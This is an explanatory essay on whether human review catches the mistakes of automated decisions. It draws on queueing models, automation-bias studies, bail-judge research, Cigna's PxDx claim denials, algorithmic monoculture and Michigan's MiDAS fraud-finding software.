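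The confidence signal was the share of 20 attempts at a question that produced the same answer. This was a poor guide on medical exam questions, because the larger of the two models was right only 79% of the time even when all its attempts agreed. On those questions, a rule that treated this share as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much extra loss as the best learning rule. The rule was much more competitive on two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative.

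### When faster handling makes the queue longer

AI can also prepare a draft decision for a person to check, which usually takes less time than doing the whole case by hand. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can lengthen the queue even when it lowers the average time per case. Suppose that checking a draft takes r hours, that the reviewer misses an error in a share m of drafts, and that each missed error later costs the same team R hours of rework on average. The human time per case is then

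r + mR.

In their example, staff without AI need an hour per case, with little variation (c² = 0.10). With AI, checking takes half an hour, but 15% of cases come back and need about two hours and 20 minutes of rework. The average falls to 0.85 hours, while c² rises to 1.25. The Pollaczek-Khinchine formula then gives these mean waits:

| New cases per hour | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 min | 42 min |
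| 0.76 | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 45 min |
| 0.9 | 4 h 57 min | 3 h 7 min |

AI makes waits longer in the quiet office, where staff already had time to spare and the occasional long rework does more harm than the saved minutes do good. In the busy office, the same saving moves staff away from their limit. The general condition, which Bartolucci and Vivo derive from the formula, is that AI shortens the mean wait if and only if

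(1 + c²ₐ)/(1 + c²ₕ) < (τₕ/τₐ)² × (1 − ρₐ)/(1 − ρₕ),

where τ is the mean human time per case, and the subscripts a and h stand for work with and without AI. The left side measures how much less predictable the work becomes. The right side is the amount of unpredictability that the queue can absorb, which grows with the time saved and with how busy the office was before.

The condition is proved for a model, and the figures in the example are illustrative. The model also assumes that the reviewer does any rework in the same sitting as the original review. If missed errors came back much later, as separate tasks at random moments, the same formula would put the crossover at about 0.52 cases an hour instead of 0.76, and AI would shorten waits over a wider range.

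If an office already has more work than it can handle, AI can stop the backlog from growing only if r + mR is less than the time a case takes without AI and the office uses AI for enough cases. With the figures above and 1.1 new cases an hour, the office would have to use AI for at least 61% of cases. At 1.2 an hour, the backlog would grow even if the office used AI for every case.

This test includes the amount of rework but not how fast the AI writes its drafts. An organisation can easily underestimate rework. If wrongly refused claimants give up, or another department handles their appeals, the reviewing team records little rework and the AI appears to save more time than it does.

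### What busy reviewers leave unchecked

Reviewers can also shorten a queue by checking less. Bartolucci and Vivo prove that this is a rational response to congestion in their model, quite apart from any tendency to defer to a machine's advice. A reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and decides how long to spend on it. Let L be the cost of a missed error, θ the cost of the delay that an hour of checking causes to other cases, and κ the rate at which checking removes risk. The reviewer should skip every draft whose chance of error is below

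θ/(κL),

and check each of the others only until the remaining risk falls to the same level. A longer queue raises θ, so more drafts go unchecked and more risk remains in those that the reviewer does check.

In one calculation, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common but kept the number of arrivals the same. The limit rose from 11% to 33%, and the checking time for a draft with a 50% chance of error fell from about 46 minutes to 13.

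This is consistent with Wang and Rachev's finding that the threshold should fall when the model drifts. Their threshold applies to the model's scores, which understate the danger once the model has drifted. When the threshold is expressed as an expected cost, it also rises whenever reviewers' time becomes scarcer.

A long queue therefore lengthens the wait for review and makes a wrong action more likely to survive it. Spending less time on each case may still be the right choice. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the rate at which radiologists read scans raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%. For the single reviewer at 95% utilisation, cutting reviews from ten minutes to five would reduce the mean wait from 190 minutes to less than five. If the radiology estimate held there too, a bank trying to stop a theft might accept the 25% higher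 risk of missing an error in exchange for the shorter wait, but an agency deciding whether to cut off someone's income might not.

Fraudsters can exploit a predictable rule. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that people who learn which cases get little review can aim just below the limit, and suggest random checks as a remedy. If the limit rises with the backlog, fraudsters could also flood the queue first to raise it.

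### Tired reviewers and lopsided caseloads

In the models so far, a reviewer's skill stays constant during the day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulated reviewers who improve briefly as they warm up and then tire. On one image task, the reviewers' accuracy started between 70% and 90%, peaked between 80% and 100%, and then declined towards a floor of 40% to 50%. On all four sets of images, an escalation rule that accounted for how many cases the reviewer had already handled was more accurate than rules that ignored this. But Zhang and colleagues chose the fatigue curves, so their results show only what an organisation could gain if its reviewers tired in this way.

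*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested 226 people who sorted pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. It found no sign of fatigue over 150 images, though that is a short session compared with a working day. Participants were less accurate on each type of galaxy when it was in the majority. They correctly classified 79% of the smooth galaxies when one in ten pictures was smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when nine in ten were. Overall accuracy was also lower in the two lopsided sets (65% and 66%, against 75% in the balanced set), but the main effect of the mix was not statistically significant.

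Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expect some variety and begin to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the lopsided sets, the longer a run had lasted, the more likely participants were to be wrong when they changed their answer. This part of the analysis was exploratory. Studies of airport security and breast cancer screening have found a different problem, in which screeners miss rare targets.

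Escalation can itself skew the mix of cases that reviewers see. Pesenti and colleagues tested three escalation methods on chest X-rays, using a dataset in which the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods sent about 10% of all cases to a person, they sent between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. If the escalation threshold moves with the backlog, the mix could change from one hour to the next. The galaxy participants, however, were not professionals, and nobody told them what mix to expect. Pesenti and colleagues propose warning reviewers that the mix may be skewed.

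Hospitals provide field data on workload and error, although the radiologists studied read images themselves and don't check a machine's decisions. According to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a review of earlier research, radiologists' errors came on average about nine hours into the shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. The rate of major discrepancies in CT scans of blood vessels and MRI scans rose from 0.15% during the day to 0.23% overnight. For X-rays, ultrasound and other CT scans, the rate rose only from 0.13% to 0.14%.

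*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* reports a slightly lower correction rate at night than during the day in an emergency department, though the difference was not significant. The department's radiologists handled about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 during the day, and the hospital required 24 hours of rest before a night shift. Because workload, rest and time of day varied together, the figures can't show how much a longer queue alone would raise the error rate. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend that organisations record the time, effort, errors and rework for each case, which would let them compare mistakes on busy and quiet days.

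## Does human review catch the machine's mistakes?

Even a rested reviewer with a short queue may approve a wrong decision or cancel a right one, and counting disagreements with the machine won't show how often this happens. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a European Data Protection Supervisor report on human oversight, cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. They might have agreed that often because they reviewed an accurate system carefully or because they barely looked at the cases.

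Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases, each with two possible outcomes, and gets 100 wrong. Two reviewers each override it 50 times, so both agree with it in 95% of cases. One reviewer is skilled and mostly overrides wrong decisions, while the other picks cases at random.

| | Errors corrected | Errors added | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Skilled reviewer | 40 | 10 | 93% |
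| Random overrides | 5 | 45 | 86% |

Overriding the machine raises accuracy only if it was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. A study of human review therefore has to compare the reviewers' decisions with the right answers.

### Do people and machines do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). If results follow a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better party's results.

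The average combines opposite effects. When people were better than the AI system at a task, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI system was better, adding a person made the results worse. This is a problem for human review because organisations have the most reason to automate tasks that the machine already does well.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52).

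Both findings can hold at once. Suppose a caseworker is right 70% of the time, a machine 90%, and the two together 85%. Working with the machine makes the caseworker 15 points more accurate, but the pair is five points less accurate than the machine alone. An agency that wants to support its staff would look at the 15-point gain, while one that already has the machine and is deciding whether to add a reviewer should look at the five-point loss.

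An agency can't settle that decision from these figures. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI system alone. Chance would explain less than 10% of the variation in results, so the average may be a poor guide to a given task. The experiments also cover many ways for people and AI to work together, including on writing and other creative work, and some measured speed instead of accuracy. The AI agents may have misread some papers. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

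The newer data give some support to escalation, in which a system decides routine cases and sends the rest to a person. Combinations of people and AI did better when the two divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. Escalation also divides the work, but by case rather than by part of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this part of their analysis is exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

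### Judges who overrule a risk score

Experiments often use volunteers who have little at stake. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) instead studied judges who decide whether a defendant stays in jail before trial. Their data come from a US city between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct before trial and recommended whether to release them. The judges saw the score and the recommendation, along with other reports, and could overrule the recommendation.

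As with blocked payments, part of the evidence is missing because nobody finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved after release. The researchers developed statistical methods to estimate the accuracy of overrides despite this gap.

One study of judges found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. These judges resemble the second reviewer in the table, who disagrees with the machine without knowing when it is wrong. The remaining 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

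Angelova and colleagues also offer suggestive evidence that the better judges were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. A court could therefore gain from restricting only some judges' discretion, if it could tell the better judges from the others. An average across all judges would not show this possible gain.

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons largely unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that judges face less blame for a mistake when they can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. The study can't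 show whether the additional lenient decisions were mistakes, because it measures how much recommendations change judges' decisions.

Staff at a child-maltreatment hotline, who use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, provide a more encouraging example. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a software glitch that had produced wrong scores in some cases. Staff followed the tool less often when the score was wrong, so they could detect at least some of its errors. Such a glitch may be easier to notice than a subtle mistake in a working model, because the score can conflict with the facts in the file.

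### Why reviewers accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to defer too much to machine advice. A reviewer may follow a recommendation that the evidence contradicts, or stop looking for evidence once the machine has given an answer. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with categories suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. Some of them would therefore have read the same image correctly without the advice.

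Explanations do not reliably prevent this. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with recommendations from a machine learning model. Wrong recommendations made their choices significantly less accurate when they came with limited but easily understood explanations. *AutoAnalysis*, by contrast, found that AI helped people more in experiments where it explained its answers. The two results are compatible, because a persuasive explanation could help when the advice is right and do harm when it is wrong. If most of the advice were right, explanations would improve the average result even while making reviewers worse at catching the machine's mistakes.

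Time pressure can make automation bias worse. Cummings (2017), whose work on aviation the EDPS cites, describes how people who accept a computer's solution as correct tend to disregard contradictory information or not look for it. Looking takes time, so a deadline makes it even less likely. But a reviewer who defers under pressure is not always biased, since checking less can be a rational response to a long queue. In both cases, the reviewer approves the decision without judging the case independently.

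Loyalty to an employer also weakens human review. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some saw recommendations from a system without that design, and others saw none. According to the EDPS, participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Their review would therefore have done little to correct discrimination.

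The same problem affected Robodebt, an automated programme that the Australian government ran from 2016 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The software compared tax records with the income claimants had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Officials were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, which training officials to be more sceptical of software would not have changed.

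### Can a duty to review make matters worse?

Governments often respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that they can do harm. They permit algorithms that would seem too risky to use alone, on the condition that a person can correct them. If people mostly can't, the policy still permits the algorithm, gives a flawed system legitimacy, and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the staff who operate it.

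Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. He does not conclude that the machine should act alone. Under his proposal, a benefits agency faced with evidence of wrongful cut-offs would have to show that caseworkers catch such errors, not just add a caseworker's signature.

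The argument depends on how often oversight fails, and the evidence on that is mixed. The hotline staff noticed wrong scores, and a tenth of the judges improved on the algorithm. A defender of oversight could also point out that people with AI did better than people without it in the newer meta-analysis, so an agency might improve its decisions even with imperfect supervision. That would justify using the algorithm for advice, but not telling claimants that a person will catch its mistakes. Green objects to policies that rely on that assurance.

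The EDPS shares part of his concern. It warns against using oversight as a safety net for defective systems and lists 12 assumptions it considers mistaken.

| Mistaken assumption | The EDPS's objection or example |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It may not recognise its limits, or may have no means of escalating |
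| Automation does not influence human judgment | Wrong suggestions misled radiologists |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool that predicted reoffending |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Advisers on England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm could not change it |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override automated controls |
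| Reviewers have the means to overrule the system | Polish job-centre staff lacked time, guidance and usable information |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations made wrong drug recommendations more harmful |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Many doctors could not confidently challenge IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Reviewers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training in a violence-risk tool |
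| Reviewers are able to do it | An Uber safety driver was watching television before a fatal crash in 2018 |
| Reviewers have suitable intentions | Robodebt's targets rewarded volume |

The list is more useful for finding weak points than for estimating how often review fails. Many of its examples are accidents and scandals, which people investigated because something had gone wrong. A reviewer who quietly corrects a benefit decision leaves no comparable record. The examples also cover different tasks. A driver has seconds to intervene, while the advisers on exam grades had months but no power to do so.

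Several entries concern a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An organisation installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. A person who can't follow the machine's calculations in real time can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. That may be enough to spot an absurd debt notice, but not a plausible one with the wrong amount.

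### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

A dispute over the US health insurer Cigna concerns how little a doctor can do and still count as having made a decision. In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica, reporting jointly with The Capitol Forum, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The article described a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which compares the test or treatment on a bill with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If the two don't match, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor for denial.

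According to internal documents the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, with an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 70 doctors over those two months. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

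A bank has to act quickly to stop a thief, but Cigna was reviewing tests that patients had already received, so a slower review would not have delayed their care. A conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the bills, so Cigna had paid some claims without looking at them. Cheaper review made it worthwhile to deny claims that had been too small to dispute. For one nerve test, the company estimated that adding it to the list would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

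In one case, a fuller review overturned a denial. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. This one reversal doesn't show how many of the other denials were wrong. A count of successful appeals wouldn't show that either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

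Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides state their positions, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that they did not have to reassess the medical evidence each time because the policies already reflected it. Cigna adds that its letters gave the reason for each denial and explained how to appeal.

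If Cigna is right about its policies, a brief check might be accurate enough, because the doctor would only have to confirm that a code was missing from a list. But software can do that by itself, so a doctor adds something only by noticing what the codes leave out, such as a symptom in the patient's file that justified the test.

Six patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, alleging that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, but that an algorithm had made it instead. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). At that stage, a court generally asks whether the allegations would amount to a violation if true, so the ruling did not establish that doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim or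 that PxDx denied claims wrongly.

The court did decide some points:

- It rejected Cigna's reading of the plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". That reading conflicted with the plain language of the plans.
- It allowed claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and had violated California's unfair competition law, but only for some of the plaintiffs.
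- It dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. They were free to amend this claim but chose not to.
- It found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six patients. Cigna had supplied a sworn statement to that effect, and the patients offered no evidence against it.

The case is still open. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent a class of three million people. The schedule the parties proposed in August gives Cigna until January 2027 to respond. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

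### What a reviewer needs

Defenders of human review can reply that many of these reviewers had little chance of succeeding. A doctor with 1.2 seconds, if the figure is right, can't check a medical decision, and a job adviser whose manager forbids overrides can't correct one. On this view, review works when the reviewer has time, evidence independent of the machine, authority to overrule it, and feedback on the results. Some of these conditions are better supported than others.

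The argument for giving reviewers more time rests mostly on what happens when they have too little. Cummings links time pressure to automation bias, and the EDPS notes that content moderators at subcontractors often have only seconds to assess a flagged post. Neither shows how much an extra minute would improve accuracy. The improvement presumably depends on the task, since a reviewer can confirm that a photograph shows a driver much faster than they can judge whether the driver is breaking the law. More time also won't help a reviewer who has nothing new to look at.

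**Independent evidence.** The best evidence that reviewers need information the algorithm lacks comes from the study of judges, though it is only suggestive. The successful minority made more use of relevant information of this kind. Access alone was not enough, since the other judges could also look beyond the score, yet most of their overrides were no better than random. Reviewers may need training to distinguish facts that should change a decision from those that are merely striking.

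The reviewer's own first impression can also serve as independent evidence. In some radiology departments, clinicians record a judgment before they see the machine's, which the EDPS says can reduce automation bias. But the clinician then has to do the whole task, so the machine saves little time. Two reviewers can also assess a case without seeing each other's answers, at roughly twice the cost. An agency could do this for benefit cut-offs more easily than a bank could for card payments.

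**Authority.** Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally change the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. The advisers also had excessive workloads and too little training, so we can't tell from this case how much difference authority alone would have made. Albright's study suggests that permission to disagree may not be enough, because agreeing is safer for a judge who risks blame for departing from a recommendation but not for following it.

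Airport security has the most developed method of giving reviewers feedback. Software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends this to keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare, but gives no measured effect on accuracy. It also cites research in which exposure to a system's failures during training reduced automation bias. Bail judges receive much poorer feedback. They may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but they never learn whether a defendant they jailed would have behaved well. That could be one reason many of them overreact to salient events.

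To measure how many wrong decisions survive review, a benefits agency could adapt the airport method by placing known errors among the cases it sends to caseworkers and removing them before they affect anyone. If a caseworker caught 20 of 50 planted errors, the true detection rate would probably lie between 28% and 54%. Even the lower figure exceeds the roughly 15% that made waiting worthwhile in the invented benefit case, so this fairly weak reviewer could be worth the delay. The agency would also have to include correct decisions, to see how many the caseworker overturned, and choose realistic errors, because obvious ones would overstate the detection rate.

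## Is consistency a reason to prefer the machine?

Planted errors show how many mistakes a caseworker misses, but not whether a colleague would have decided the same claims differently. Software decides identical claims the same way, at least until someone changes it, which is a reason to use it even where it is no more accurate than people. But it also repeats its mistakes, so the same people may be affected every time.

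### What noise adds to error

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, explain the problem with teams of friends at a shooting range. If a team's shots all land close together but away from the bull's-eye, the team is biased. If the shots scatter widely, it is noisy. Kahneman, a psychologist who spent most of his career on bias, gives the relation between the two in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

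mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. The equation follows from splitting each error into the average, b, and a deviation from it, d. The squared error is then b² + 2bd + d². Averaging over all the errors removes the middle term, because the deviations average to zero.

Suppose a claimant received £500 too much and several caseworkers estimate the overpayment. Their estimates are £30 too high on average, with a standard deviation of £40. The mean squared error is 900 + 1,600 = 2,500, the same as if every estimate were wrong by £50. Software with the same bias and no noise would be wrong by £30 every time, giving a mean squared error of 900. Even if the software were more biased than the staff, it would have a lower mean squared error as long as its bias stayed below £50.

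Kahneman suspects that noise often causes more error than bias does. In an interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist (2019), he says his interest in noise began with an experiment at an insurance company. Underwriters, who set premiums, priced the same realistic cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% of their average premium, but the actual difference was about 50%, as when one quotes £7,500 and another quotes £12,500 for the same customer.

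The equation applies less neatly to yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a share p of caseworkers would accuse an innocent claimant of fraud. If an accusation counts as 1 and clearing the claimant counts as 0, the bias is p, so the squared bias is p². The squared noise is p(1 − p), and the two add up to p. Removing the noise while keeping the bias would require an answer of p, but software has to answer 0 or 1. If it adopts the majority view, it clears an innocent claimant whom 10% of caseworkers would have accused, and it accuses one whom 60% would have accused. The second claimant would have had a 40% chance of being cleared by a caseworker, but the software will always accuse them.

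### Bail decisions

The best-known evidence that a model can outperform inconsistent people comes from bail hearings. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict who would fail to return to court, using data on the defendants whom judges had released.

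The researchers partly got around the gap in the evidence on jailed defendants by using the facts that some judges release more people than others and that cases reach judges more or less at random. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and had the model choose some of them to jail until its jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. They then compared the results of the model's choices with the stricter judges' results.

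In a simulation of the full caseload, the model reduced crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jailed about 42% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" in the New York data mainly meant missing a court date. The model also did better on violent crime, and it could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

These gains come from better prediction as well as from less noise, so they aren't all evidence for the value of consistency. In a more relevant part of the study, the researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that a key problem was judges responding to irrelevant variation as if it were informative.

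The estimates have limits. In the simulation the model makes the decision, whereas courts usually give judges a score and let them overrule it. The simulation also relies on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records, but a judge may have jailed someone because of a fact the records omit. Letting the model decide every case would also lose the best judges' corrections. In Angelova and colleagues' later study, one judge in ten outperformed the algorithm when overruling it.

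### The same errors, distributed differently

The machine can make fewer errors in total and still leave some people much worse off. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 cases, one per person. Caseworkers get 10% wrong, scattered at random. Software gets 6% wrong, but all 600 errors fall on the 1,000 people with irregular incomes.

| | Caseworkers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 1,000 people with irregular incomes | 100 | 600 |
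| Errors among 9,000 other people | 900 | 0 |
| Total errors | 1,000 | 600 |
| Risk for a person with an irregular income | 10% | 60% |
| Risk for anyone else | 10% | 0% |

The software makes 400 fewer mistakes, and nine people in ten no longer risk a wrong decision. The remaining tenth are six times as likely to receive one as before.

The difference grows if the agency repeats the check. Over four rounds, caseworkers have a one in 10,000 chance of wronging any given person every time, so this would happen to about one person. If incomes stay irregular in the same way, the software wrongs the same 600 people four times each. The software still makes fewer mistakes in total, 2,400 compared with the caseworkers' 4,000. But someone who misses one payment may be able to borrow from a friend, while someone who misses four in a row may lose a home. If harm rises steeply with repetition, the software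 could do more harm overall.

Independent errors also make a second opinion useful. If everyone wronged by a caseworker asked a second, equally accurate caseworker to decide again, about 100 of the 1,000 errors would remain, whereas running the software again would leave all 600 of its errors in place.

The numbers in this example were chosen to make the conflict plain. Human errors are rarely spread randomly across claimants, since caseworkers who share training and prejudices may all misjudge the same people. If the caseworkers' 1,000 errors also fell mostly on people with irregular incomes, the software would be better for that group too.

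### When many institutions use one algorithm

Someone wrongly refused by one lender can try another, unless the other lender uses the same software. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, base their objection on this difference. They argue that a single arbitrary decision, one that doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims, usually wrongs nobody. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but applicants have no general right to an employer who chooses well.

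On their view, the moral problem begins when many employers or lenders apply the same rule and shut a person out of a large part of the market. How serious this is depends on how much of the market the rule covers and how important the opportunity is. Even an accurate rule may then need a better justification than the profit of the firms that use it, and an arbitrary rule lacks even that justification.

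Using different suppliers may not solve the problem. Creel and Hellman note that image-recognition programs trained by different teams on the same photo collection, ImageNet, make some of the same mistakes. Lenders that train separate models on similar credit records could likewise refuse the same people.

The claim about single decisions concerns fields without fixed criteria, such as private hiring. A benefits agency must apply criteria set by law, so even one wrong refusal wrongs the claimant. Because the agency is normally the only body that pays the benefit, its mistake can also exclude someone completely, even if no other institution repeats it.

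*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can also lower the overall quality of decisions. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates either with its own evaluators or with an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

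The theorem has two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on each must still be better on average than its second choice. A firm that hires second must also do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate competitor leaves better candidates. Under these conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the evaluators and that each firm should use whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

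The loss occurs because the second firm has to take the next name on the same list the first firm used. If the list ranks candidates wrongly, the error affects both firms, whereas the second firm's own evaluators would have judged the candidates independently. A sufficiently accurate algorithm avoids the loss, since a nearly perfect list leads both firms to the best candidates.

Raghavan also co-wrote the most detailed reply to these worries, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, using a shared algorithm instead of separate ones can change who misses out, but not how many people do. With three candidates, two jobs and effectively random rankings, each candidate misses out in two of the six possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate ones, which is a third of the time either way.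 They accept that several independent algorithms contain more information than one of similar quality, but an organisation with access to them all could combine them into a single algorithm that does at least as well.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that a shared algorithm doesn't seem to pose a grave risk in its model of a hiring market, for which it derives a tight bound on the loss of welfare. It leaves other models for later work.

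The reply works better for jobs than for many of the decisions that machines make quickly. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, separate algorithms give a person more chances, but they object that this result depends on there being more jobs. But a bank can open an account for everyone who passes its checks, and an agency can pay every eligible claimant. Suppose each of three banks wrongly turns away 10% of honest customers. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of honest customers are turned away by all three. If the banks share an algorithm, the figure is 10%. For banks that use similar data, it would fall in between.

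Creel and Hellman propose breaking up the pattern of exclusion, even if the total number of mistakes stays the same. Several models often perform equally well but make mistakes about different people, so firms could choose among them at random. This would bring back some of the noise that Kahneman and colleagues want to remove. Random choice may be fair for jobs, where any selection rule disappoints qualified people. It is much harder to justify for a benefit, because two people with identical claims could get different answers when the law entitles both to the same answer.

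### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, on 1 October 2013. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the software compared the wages that employers reported each quarter with the agency's benefit records. If an employer hadn't itemised the wages by week, the software divided them equally among the 13 weeks of the quarter. Someone who earned $5,200 in four weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other nine would appear to have earned $400 every week, including the nine without work.

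The software then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer arrived within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it found that the claimant had committed fraud intentionally. It made the same finding if the claimant gave "I needed the money" as a reason for claiming, even if the claimant denied having provided false information. Many people never saw the questions, because MiDAS checked claims from the previous six years and kept writing to addresses that had already returned letters.

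A fraud finding required the claimant to repay the money with interest, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant didn't pay, the agency could seize tax refunds and wages. The agency demanded that one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380 after she didn't answer the questionnaire.

Staff took part in some cases, but those who decided on fraud could use the same decision trees as the software. Staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it too harsh on claimants, and one of the contractors had recommended automation partly to overcome this reluctance. Some of the variation that the software removed may therefore have come from caseworkers who doubted that a claimant had meant to cheat.

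The agency later reviewed the findings made between October 2013 and August 2015, which concerned 49,910 people. The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results for people who had not appealed:

| How the agency had decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
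| Program, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | about 70% |

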